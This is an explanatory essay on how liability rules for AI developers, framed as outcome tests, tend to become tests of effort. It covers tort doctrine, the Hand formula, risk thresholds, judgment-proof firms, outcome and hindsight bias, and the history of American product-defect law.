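# Why rules meant to judge AI developers by results end up judging their effort

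## Two ways to judge a developer: by what happened or by the care it took

AI developers are the companies that train and release AI models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. The rules on harm their models may cause come from the general law of accidents, which courts apply, from statutes on AI, and from the companies' own safety policies. Such a rule can judge a developer in two ways. An outcome test judges it by what happened or how much risk remains, regardless of the care it took. An effort test judges it by the care it took, the procedure it followed or the measures it adopted.

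Many rules for AI developers sound like outcome tests. For example, a company must pay if a catastrophe happens, or may release a model only if it is safe. But such rules may tend to end up as effort tests. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) says this has happened in American courts in general, which have "backtracked on strict liability doctrines" and returned to asking about carelessness, partly because people see the results as fairer. Whether the same is true across the rules for AI is an open question. Answering it requires some terms, mostly from tort law, the branch of law under which an injured person sues whoever caused the injury.

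### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm they caused, without proof of fault. The injured person has to show that the defendant caused the harm, and a spotless safety record is no defence. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the classic reason from an English judgment of 1880: whoever uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and if the profits will not cover the damage, the public is better off without it.

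Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same position. Choi explains that an AI developer could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique but would not need to have adopted cutting-edge research. Following industry practice is not a full defense if the whole industry is lax. Doctors and lawyers are instead held to a standard of customary care, which they meet by following an established practice of their profession, even a minority one.

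How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank. Tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before she broke loose and nobody on board noticed the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the judgment on who should bear the loss, wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the resulting injury and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

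B < P × L

Hand applied the formula without figures, pointing to the crowded harbour, the short January days and the haste of wartime work. He allowed that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", but held that the company should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Economists later made the formula a general test for any extra precaution, with P as the amount by which the precaution lowers the chance of the loss. (The test Hand himself used was somewhat different, according to Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*.) Take a software filter that would cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion loss by half a percentage point:

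0.005 × $2,000,000,000 = $10,000,000

A developer that declines the filter is negligent if it costs $5 million a year, and not negligent if it costs $15 million.

A developer under strict liability has reason to do the same calculation. It would have to pay the $2 billion itself, so, provided it can pay, it gains by buying the filter at $5 million and refusing it at $15 million. If it refuses the filter at $15 million and the harm occurs, the victims bear the loss under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability. In a negligence case a court also has to estimate P, which may be unknown for a new kind of AI misuse. Strict liability leaves the estimate to the developer, who usually knows more. Choi adds that if developers do not know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability cannot draw out that knowledge and works only as a deterrent penalty.

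### Obligations of result and obligations of means

Continental European lawyers draw a similar distinction, mostly in contract law. The French jurist René Demogue proposed it in 1925, and other scholars adopted it to reconcile two articles of the Napoleonic Code, according to *Le point sur les obligations de moyens et de résultat* (Colson, 2024). One article excused a party who had been diligent, while the other excused a party only if an outside cause had prevented performance.

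Under an obligation of means, a party must take all the care of a prudent person, and the other side has to prove that it did not. Under an obligation of result, the other side only has to show that the promised result was not achieved, and the party avoids liability only by proving force majeure, an outside event beyond its control. A surgeon has an obligation of result to operate on the correct knee, but only an obligation of means in trying to cure the patient. Similarly, a lawyer must meet the filing deadline but does not promise to win the case. Belgium's Civil Code has included both definitions since 2023.

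Belgian courts and scholars also recognise intermediate grades of obligation. Under what Colson calls an attenuated obligation of result, a party that fails to achieve the result is liable unless it proves that it committed no fault. This is an effort test with the burden of proof reversed, but it is easy to mistake for an outcome test.

When a contract does not make clear which kind of duty it creates, the model rules of UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute for private law, give judges factors to consider, including the wording, the price, the degree of risk normally involved and the other party's influence on performance. Fontaine, in *Unidroit Principles for International Contracts*, a draft commentary from 1993, illustrates the risk factor with a space agency whose past launches failed 22% of the time. Nobody can expect the agency to guarantee that a satellite will reach orbit,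 but a firm that agrees to deliver twenty tons of steel on 30 June must deliver it that day.

An AI developer looks more like the space agency, because it cannot be sure how its model will behave and users strongly influence what the model does. But other factors in Colson's account favor an obligation of result, which courts find more readily when the party is a professional or when failure could cause bodily injury. Some scholars would drop the distinction altogether. *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, argues that it rests on a mistaken account of why promises bind.

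The "result" a duty requires may be only the adoption of a policy. The International Court of Justice used the same pair of terms in its 2025 opinion on climate change. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, states owe best efforts on matters such as developing cleaner technology, and owe a result on matters such as adopting national climate policies. A state can adopt such a policy while its emissions rise. Similarly, a duty to publish an AI safety policy looks strict because a company either has published one or has not, but it is still an effort test because compliance doesn't depend on whether the model is safe.

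### What opens a case and what settles it

Any rule has a trigger, the event that allows a case to be opened, such as a death, a security breach or a planned release. It also has a deciding standard, the question that settles the case. The two can be very different, as they are in negligence law. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, Choi notes, but nobody can sue for negligence, because there is no injury. Once there is an injury, the argument is largely about the driver's care. So a rule is not an outcome test just because it mentions harm.

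Some rules and practices for AI developers do not wait for harm at all. Four of them recur below.

- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It usually comes before a release, and in principle it stands or falls by residual risk, the risk that remains after all adopted precautions.

- A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on the dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. It may set a level of risk that the company will not exceed, or list safeguards that the company will put in place.

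- In an audit, an examiner checks a developer against a set of criteria. The criteria can concern how the model behaves or how the company runs its procedures.

- A bounty is a reward that a company offers to outsiders who find a flaw in its system. The finder earns it by demonstrating the flaw, however little work the search took.

### One incident under five rules

An invented case shows how much turns on the deciding standard. A developer tests a new model for its ability to help with attacks on power grids. The tests show that it can help, so the company adds a filter that blocks most such requests. It considers a second filter, the one from the sum above, and declines it because it would cost $15 million a year. After release, an attacker breaks a plan into harmless-looking questions, gets the model's help with each of them, and destroys $2 billion worth of grid equipment. (The damage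 is physical because American courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss.)

Under strict liability, if the equipment's owners show that the model helped to cause their loss, the developer owes $2 billion, however carefully it tested the model. Courts are unlikely to adopt such a simple rule for misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and thinks it highly implausible that the developer should pay merely for having released it. A narrower rule could cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities. Someone would then have to decide which capabilities qualify, and it is unclear whether the ability to find weaknesses in ordinary code would.

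In a negligence suit, the owners must first persuade the court that the developer had a duty to guard against criminals. Courts often recognize such a duty, but not always. The court must then decide whether the developer took reasonable care. The second filter would have cost $15 million to avert an expected loss of $10 million, so the developer was entitled to go without it, and the owners bear the $2 billion loss.

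A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so every unit of the product has it. Suppose the court treats the model as a product and applies the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its avoidable risks outweigh the cost of avoiding them. Under the California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, the injured side must prove that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, and the developer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers the likelihood and gravity of the harm and the feasibility and cost of a safer alternative. These are roughly Hand's quantities, and on the figures given the developer should win. But the burden of proving how they balance has moved to the developer, so it may lose if nobody can establish the half a percentage point. In a negligence suit, the same gap in the evidence would hurt the owners.

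Now suppose the only applicable law penalises departures from the developer's own framework. In that framework, the developer promised to test for this kind of misuse and to add a filter if the test found a danger. It did both, so it owes nothing. If it had skipped the test, it would have owed a penalty even if no attack had happened.

The last rule is a safe harbour, which protects a developer from liability if it has met stated conditions. Here the conditions are that the developer published a safety protocol, followed it, published a report with the release, and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer meets them all, so it owes nothing. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, a bill that went back to committee in May 2026, has roughly this form.

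Change one fact, so that the second filter would have cost $5 million, and the rules separate further.

| Rule | Question that settles the case | Filter at $15 million | Filter at $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Did the model cause the loss? | Developer pays | Developer pays |
| Negligence | Did the developer take reasonable care? | Owners bear the loss | Developer pays |
| Design defect | Do the design's benefits outweigh its risks? | Owners bear the loss, if the developer can prove its figures | Developer pays |
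| Own-framework law | Did the developer keep to its framework? | No penalty | No penalty |
| Safe harbour | Did it publish and follow its protocol, without recklessness? | Owners bear the loss | Owners bear the loss, unless a court finds recklessness |

Effort tests evidently differ considerably in how strict they are. A developer that skipped a cheap and useful filter is still liable under negligence, because a court decides how much care was due. Under the own-framework law and the safe harbour, the developer largely writes the standard itself.

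### How an outcome test can turn into an effort test

There are at least five ways for the change to happen.

1. **Harm only opens the case.** A statute attaches a penalty to a catastrophe, but nobody pays until a court also finds a breach of some duty of care or procedure.

2. **Reasonableness defines the bad outcome.** The law penalises a "defect" or an "unreasonable risk", and to find one a jury has to compare precautions with their cost. American product law went this way.

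3. **Measures stand in for a risk that nobody can measure.** A reviewer is supposed to judge whether the chance of a disaster is low enough. No method yields the number, so the reviewer checks which tests and safeguards are in place.

4. **Care sets the size of the penalty.** The developer is liable regardless of fault, but the sum depends on its conduct. Even under strict liability, Ramakrishnan points out, evidence of culpability can open the way to punitive damages, which come on top of compensation.

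5. **The promise itself changes.** A company that undertook to keep a risk below some level rewrites the undertaking as a list of things it will do.

A rewritten promise is easy to detect by comparing the two versions. In the other cases the wording may stay the same, so one has to follow actual disputes to the end to see what settled them.

The most direct evidence against the claim of drift would be cases in which a developer caused harm and had to pay in full despite its record of care. Strict rules in other industries that have stayed strict for decades would also count, as would a shift from judging effort to judging results. Ramakrishnan proposes such a shift, in which a jury could find a developer negligent from its model's behaviour alone if the model did something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a suicidal user to kill themselves. A stronger version would require the developer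 to prove that it had been careful.

Rules that tested effort from the start are not evidence of a drift from judging results to judging effort. An ordinary negligence suit against an AI company, for example, is no evidence either way, because negligence has always judged care. A change that lawmakers or judges make openly and for stated reasons is harder to classify. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) recommends such a change, with strict liability while AI is new and a standard of care once it has become part of ordinary life. Courts that followed this advice would be choosing to move from judging results to judging effort.

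## Why evidence of care enters a test of results

Courts and regulators have reasons to look at a firm's care that have little to do with AI in particular. A catastrophe may be too rare for anyone to measure its probability. The firm that causes it may be unable to pay for the damage. A record of precautions may reveal more about a firm's conduct than the result does. And people who know the outcome tend to judge earlier decisions by it, which complicates effort tests as well as outcome tests.

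### Harm too rare to count

Suppose a rule lets a developer keep a model on the market only if the model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The most direct proof would be a record with no catastrophes, but how long would that record have to be?

Let p be the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and assume that it stays the same and that one year's luck does not affect the next. The chance of n years in a row without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A short clean record proves little, because a system exactly at the limit would get through ten years unharmed 99% of the time. For 95% confidence, the record must be so long that a system at the limit would get through it only 5% of the time:

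(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is about −p, so

n ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If p is 1 in 1,000, n is about 3,000 system-years, where a system-year is one system in use for one year. If ten companies each had one comparable system and pooled their records, they would need about 300 years.

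Results can show that a system is dangerous much sooner than they can show that one is safe. A system at the risk limit would have only about a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first five years, so a catastrophe in that time is strong evidence that the risk was too high. Confirming that a system is safe would take millennia of results, but a rule that applies before release requires that confirmation.

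Engineers met this problem decades ago in software for aircraft and trains. The most frequently quoted requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. That is not as extravagant as it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a test without failures can show. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

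t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so an even chance of running a billion more hours without failure requires a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that show up often are found first. In one command and control system, total test time had to grow almost twelvefold for the average time between failures to grow less than fourfold.

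If tests cannot supply the confidence, it has to come from what the observer believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini describe software that needs an even chance of running a million hours without failure, but whose maker will test it for only a thousand. The observer must essentially believe before the test begins that the software meets this requirement. That belief would rest on the methods used to make the software, the team's experience and the simplicity of the design, so evidence of care enters a question that was purely about results.

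But Littlewood and Strigini did not find that evidence strong either. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. Even this assumes that the products are alike, and nobody knows how to measure that for software. Combining a good process with a clean test helps only modestly. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing while acknowledging that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. So a reviewer can check the process more easily than the risk, but is no closer to knowing the risk after doing so.

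Driverless cars posed the same problem. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it is no worse. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock estimated that testing would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, depending on what it was meant to show. The fleets of the time would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

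AI models are even harder to judge by their records. A car fleet drives roughly the same roads every year, but attackers learn from one another and developers keep replacing their models, so neither assumption behind the rule of three reliably holds. The record of last year's model is evidence about this year's only to the extent that the two are alike.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

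AI companies can base release decisions on two main kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is an outcome test that limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, for example how much a model may add to the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. A capability threshold requires extra safeguards once a model can do a specified thing, such as help a novice acquire a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls risk thresholds more principled but advises companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds.

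There are four arguments for risk thresholds. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, while a capability may turn out to be harmless. Risk thresholds also allow cyber and biological dangers to be measured in the same units, such as expected deaths. They leave the company free to find the cheapest effective safeguard. And they set the acceptable level of risk in advance, before the company can argue that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

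The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers poorly understand why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A company that must keep its estimate below a set number also has an incentive to estimate low, and the uncertainty lets it do so without obviously cheating. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base its decisions mostly on the capability thresholds. Until risk estimates improve, they should inform those decisions but not determine them.

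A capability threshold in itself tests what a model can do, not how much effort the company makes. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company must put the matching safeguards in place, and a reviewer checks whether it has done so. This check is still based on an outcome test only if someone had earlier estimated that those safeguards would keep the risk below a stated limit.

Regulators also judge effort in industries with long accident records. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the regulator judges whether the firm has done enough to reduce the risk. The risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard used in many industries, which usually means that a firm must keep adding precautions until their cost is grossly disproportionate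 to the benefit. This resembles Hand's comparison of burden and expected loss, weighted in favour of safety.

Since 2024 several groups have tried to make the numbers usable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) objects that capabilities are only the source of risk. It breaks a danger into scenarios and estimates how often someone starts each one, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm follows. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes what would be needed to turn verbal thresholds for cyberattacks into probabilities with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events linked by conditional probabilities.

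Judging by OpenAI's framework, companies had still not stated their risk tolerance fully in numbers by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework a score of 0% on this criterion. The framework described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it attached no probability to any specific risk.

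The most detailed recent attempt shows where the obstacle lies. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected yearly harm from a type of attack as

number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

and subtract the same product for a world without AI assistance. For cyberattacks they could at least fill in the formula, though they describe their parameter values as illustrative. The starting figure alone, the yearly damage from cybercrime without AI, is about $500 billion with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. For biological weapons the evidence was too thin to support any number. For AI systems that automate AI research, they gave up on expected harm and proposed a limit based on how fast AI progress speeds up.

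Anterola and colleagues also found that the companies' verbal thresholds measure different things. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, as of September 2025, referred to added expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's referred to abilities, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well defended target from start to finish. The same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists estimating severity and likelihood among the field's unsolved problems.

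The caution of 2024 therefore looks justified for biological risk and somewhat less so for cybercrime, where incidents are common enough to count. Even for cybercrime, a company can easily dispute a threshold that depends on guessed inputs. The same difficulty arises when a reviewer has to accept or reject a safety case.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

Strict liability avoids the measurement problem by making the firm pay for harm after it occurs. This works only if the firm can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed firms that cannot. Such a firm treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to them, because it has nothing more to lose. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

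In Shavell's model a firm chooses a level of care x, which costs it x and lowers the probability p(x) of an accident with loss L. The best level for society minimises the total

x + p(x) × L

Under strict liability, a risk-neutral firm with assets y smaller than L instead minimises roughly x + p(x) × y. It counts the full cost of care but only part of the loss, so it takes too little care. Under negligence, the firm's choice is more clear-cut because taking the required care removes its liability completely.

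Consider an AI developer with assets of $20 billion whose model could cause $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $300 million would cut the chance of that harm from 2% to 1%. Its value to society is

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

so the developer ought to buy it. Whether it will depends on the rule.

| Rule and assets | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving | Buys it for $300 million? |
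|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, able to pay in full | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| Strict liability, $20 billion in assets | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million | No |
| Negligence, $20 billion in assets | $400 million | $0 | $400 million | Yes |

The precaution halves the chance of the disaster. Under strict liability it also halves the chance that the developer loses everything, while under negligence it removes that threat altogether. On these figures, strict liability induces the purchase only if the developer has more than $30 billion, while negligence does so if the developer has at least $15 billion. Below $15 billion, neither rule works. Negligence therefore lets the law influence more firms, but it does not solve the problem for a small firm with a very dangerous model.

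Economists disagree about how generally the ranking holds. Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money, so it doesn't reduce what the firm could pay victims. If care costs money, a firm that an accident would bankrupt is partly spending money that victims would otherwise have received, which makes care cheaper for it under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that firms may then take more care under strict liability than under negligence, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan reach the same conclusion in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. In the example the effect is tiny. The developer would lose the $300 million anyway in the 1% of cases that end in disaster, so the precaution effectively costs it $297 million, still well above the $200 million it saves. The effect matters more when accidents are likely and care uses up much of a firm's wealth.

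A more serious problem for AI is that a negligence suit may fail, as in the power-grid case, if nobody can prove how much the precaution would have reduced the risk. It would take centuries of records to distinguish a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one, so a court would have to rely on expert judgment or on a list of precautions drawn up in advance.

Although the developer takes more care, victims still face an expected loss of $1 billion a year after it has bought the precaution, and they can recover none of it. Under strict liability they could at least claim the $20 billion. The developer also has no reason to consider that loss when deciding how many models to release. Lawmakers can instead keep the outcome test and address the shortage of assets directly, for instance by requiring insurance.

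### What a record of effort adds

Economists who study contracts have another argument for looking at effort, one that doesn't depend on bankruptcy. An owner who hires a manager can see the profit but not how hard the manager works, and profit depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Economists call this problem moral hazard. If pay depends on profit alone, the manager has a reason to work but also bears the risk of bad luck, and will want extra pay for bearing it. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derived the condition under which the owner can do better by also using other information.

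Let a be the effort, x the result and y some further signal, such as an inspector's report. In the simplest version, where the owner is indifferent to risk, the best payment s after seeing x and y satisfies

1 / u′(s) = λ + μ × fₐ(x, y | a) / f(x, y | a)

u′(s) is the value to the manager of one more dollar. This value falls as pay rises, so a larger right-hand side means higher pay. The function f gives the probability of seeing x and y together when effort is a, and fₐ is the rate at which that probability grows with effort. The constants λ and μ are set so that the manager accepts the job and has a reason to work. Under the formula, pay is higher when the evidence is of a kind that more effort makes more likely, and lower when more effort makes it less likely.

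The contract can ignore y only if the fraction stays the same for every value of y once x is known. Statisticians then call x a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains everything the two observations reveal about effort. In every other case the best contract uses y, a result known as the informativeness principle, as course slides from Duke University (2025) explain. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the intuition that better information about what someone did reduces the premium they demand for bearing risk.

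The principle also supports looking at care when the public takes the place of the owner and an AI developer takes the place of the manager. The argument is especially strong when harm is rare. The developer above has a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe if it buys the precaution and a 2% chance if it does not. A catastrophe therefore doubles the odds that it was careless, but a year without one, which is far more common, raises the odds that it was careful by only about 1%. An inspection can be done every year, and if it is right 95% of the time about whether the precaution is in place, a favourable report multiplies the odds of care by 19.

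The principle holds only under certain conditions, some of which fit AI developers badly. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk. Such a firm can bear the whole result, and strict liability makes it do so if it is rich enough to pay. Large companies with many shareholders may be close to indifferent to the risk of ordinary losses. But if a catastrophe exceeds their assets, they no longer bear the whole result, and the problem Shavell described returns. Holmström's proof also assumes that the agent's best effort can be identified by finding a point where a small change brings no gain, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* examines what remains without that assumption.

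A practical condition that matters more for regulation is that the signal must still reflect effort once money depends on it. An inspector's test of a filter may do so, but a safety report that the developer writes about itself may only reflect effort spent on writing reports. Inspections also cost money, which the basic model leaves out.

Even where the conditions hold, the principle gives no reason to ignore the result. A catastrophe is evidence about effort, so the best contract normally uses both the harm and the record of care. A larger penalty for harm when the developer was careless fits the theory well. A rule that cancels all liability for developers who comply with a checklist fits only if the checklist already reveals everything about effort that the harm could reveal. Real contracts often ignore the principle. According to VoxEU, many chief executives receive bonuses that are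 not adjusted for their industry's performance, so they earn more when the whole industry has been lucky.

### Judging a decision after seeing how it ended

In economic models, whoever judges the evidence gives it the right weight. Psychologists have tested whether people do. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments in which students rated other people's decisions. The students knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known, as well as the outcome.

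In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician went ahead. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, decisions with good outcomes scored 0.70 higher. Each student rated both versions, which should have made it easier to be consistent. Students still rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of the pairs, and higher after a failure in only 9%.

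The experimenters asked the last eight students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said they should not and one was unsure, but those seven had still shown the bias.

People reading the medical cases might suspect that the doctor knew more than they did, so Baron and Hershey also tried simple gambles, where nothing more could be known. Choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 scored 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 when the gamble paid off, and −6.5 when it did not. In the last experiment, each of 111 students read about a fellow student who picked card decks for them both, saw only one outcome, and said how willing they would be to let that student choose again. Among those who read that the student had tried an unknown deck first and that both draws had won, 13 became more willing and 1 less. When both draws had lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less. Yet the student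 who lost had reasoned better, because switching decks after a bad card was sensible, whereas the student who won had abandoned a deck that looked promising.

The original samples were small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment in a preregistered online study with 692 participants and again found that outcomes affected the ratings (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

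A related error is hindsight bias, in which people who know that something happened overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how it affects negligence verdicts. They gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording with slides about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 to watch the bridge each winter, and a flood caused by debris under the bridge would do $1 million of damage. Under Hand's formula, the operator was therefore worth the money if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. A witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past sixty years.

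One group acted as a planning committee and heard the evidence before any flood. The others acted as jurors and heard almost the same evidence after the city had declined to hire the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Twenty-four percent of the planners would have hired the operator, but 57.7% of the jurors in the second group held the city liable for not doing so. In the third group, the judge warned the jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of other ways events could have gone, but 56% still held the city liable.

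The experiment has limits, as Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge. The participants were students who decided alone instead of deliberating as a jury. They heard nothing about the burden of proof, which may have enlarged the effect. A trial may also draw more attention to blame than a planning meeting does. The gap does not prove that the planners were right, because some of it may come from people underestimating dangers that have not yet materialised.

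Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, treat the two biases as independent effects on how people evaluate decisions. If so, correcting a juror's estimate of how likely a bad outcome was would not be enough, because the outcome can lower the rating of a decision even when everyone agrees on the odds.

An effort test applied after a disaster is partly an outcome test in practice, because the disaster makes the precautions look worse than they did beforehand. A developer may lose in court over a defensible choice, while one that took a reckless chance and got lucky will probably never face a court. Strict liability avoids this hindsight error because nobody has to reconstruct what seemed reasonable at the time.

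The remedy, however, leads to more evidence about care. Negligence law requires a court to judge defendants by what they knew, or should have known, before the injury. To do that despite hindsight, the court needs evidence from before the injury, such as test results, internal warnings and the reasons given for rejecting a safeguard. Baron and Hershey suggest reanalysing a bad outcome from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss hiding the outcome from jurors while they decide on negligence, but jurors would almost certainly guess that there had been an accident.

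A bad result is a legitimate reason for suspicion when the decision maker knew things that the judge does not. Baron and Hershey say this applies especially when decision makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators. They could identify an outcome bias in their students' judgments only because their experiment had removed all such hidden knowledge. An AI developer usually knows far more about its model than a court does. Courts have not settled how much weight the result should carry, and *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, finds that they decide this in a "scattershot fashion". A developer that cannot predict how a court will treat a disaster has good reason to document its precautions beforehand, including those that do little to make the model safer.

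## How the test for a defective product came to ask what was reasonable

American courts have held manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since 1963, so product law shows what can happen to an outcome test over decades. If a product leaves the factory with a flaw, the manufacturer still has to pay, however careful it was. But if the design itself is dangerous, most courts now ask whether the manufacturer should have chosen a different one, which is close to asking whether it was careless. English judges took a stricter approach in 2001 and have since partly retreated from it.

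### A rule written with flawed products in mind

In 1957 William Greenman was making a wooden chalice on a Shopsmith, a home power tool, when the wood flew out and struck him on the head. He won $65,000 from the manufacturer, which argued on appeal that he had been too slow to give the notice that sales law required. Traynor (1963), in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc*, held for the Supreme Court of California that the sales rules did not decide the matter. The court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it markets a product knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. It wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of such injuries, rather than people who are "powerless to protect themselves".

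The injured person still had to prove a defect under this rule, even though it reads like an outcome test, and Greenman's proof concerned a choice the maker had made. His experts testified that the set screws holding the machine together were inadequate and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident. Traynor noted that the jury could reasonably have found negligence on that evidence, so Greenman probably didn't need the rule of strict liability for products that his case established.

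The rule soon spread to other states through the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and professors whose Restatements summarise American common law. Courts often adopt the Restatements but do not have to. Section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965) made sellers liable for harm from any product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user", even if they had "exercised all possible care". Rothstein and Coleman (2022), in *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence*, describe how the section's scope grew as it was drafted. The 1961 draft covered only food, the next added products for intimate bodily use, and the 1964 draft covered all products. By 1976, 42 states and the District of Columbia had adopted strict liability for products.

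A test that applies despite "all possible care" is about as plain an outcome test as anyone could write. But a jury that reads the words "unreasonably dangerous" may ask how much danger is reasonable, and for a while it was unclear which phrase would matter more. Twerski and Henderson write in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that the drafters were thinking almost entirely of manufacturing flaws and designs that plainly malfunction. Hardly any ordinary design cases reached juries in the 1960s and early 1970s, so nobody had to work out what strict liability for a design would mean.

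William Prosser, who drafted section 402A, did not expect it to change many results. Rothstein and Coleman quote his guess that perhaps not one claim in a hundred against manufacturers would succeed under strict liability but fail under negligence.

### California lets the jury weigh risks and benefits

California's judges first tried to keep reasonableness out of the test. In a 1972 case, *Cronin v. J. B. E. Olson Corp.*, a flawed metal clasp on a bread truck broke in a crash, and the sliding trays pushed the driver through the windshield. The court refused to make him prove that the truck was "unreasonably dangerous", because that requirement "rings of negligence". It also worried that the phrase would protect makers of obviously dangerous products, since an ordinary buyer expects those to be dangerous. But the ruling left many trial judges unsure how to explain "defect" to a jury.

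The court gave an explanation six years later, in a case brought by Ray Barker. Barker, who had little training on the machine, was using a high-lift loader to raise lumber to the second storey of a building on steeply sloping ground. The load seemed to tip, his coworkers shouted at him to jump, and a falling piece of lumber hit him as he scrambled away. His expert said the loader should have had a seat belt, a roll bar and outriggers (mechanical arms that reach the ground and steady the machine). The maker's experts replied that outriggers would only have given it the abilities of a crane, that such a bulky machine would not roll over completely, and that a seat belt would slow an operator who had to get out. The jury sided with the maker, ten to two.

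Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, reversed the verdict because the trial judge had told the jury to look for an unreasonable danger. He then gave injured people two ways to establish a design defect:

- The product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use.

- The design caused the injury, and the maker cannot prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

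California's current jury instruction uses the risk-utility test and puts the burden of proof on the maker. The jury may consider how likely and how serious the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what new drawbacks it would have had.

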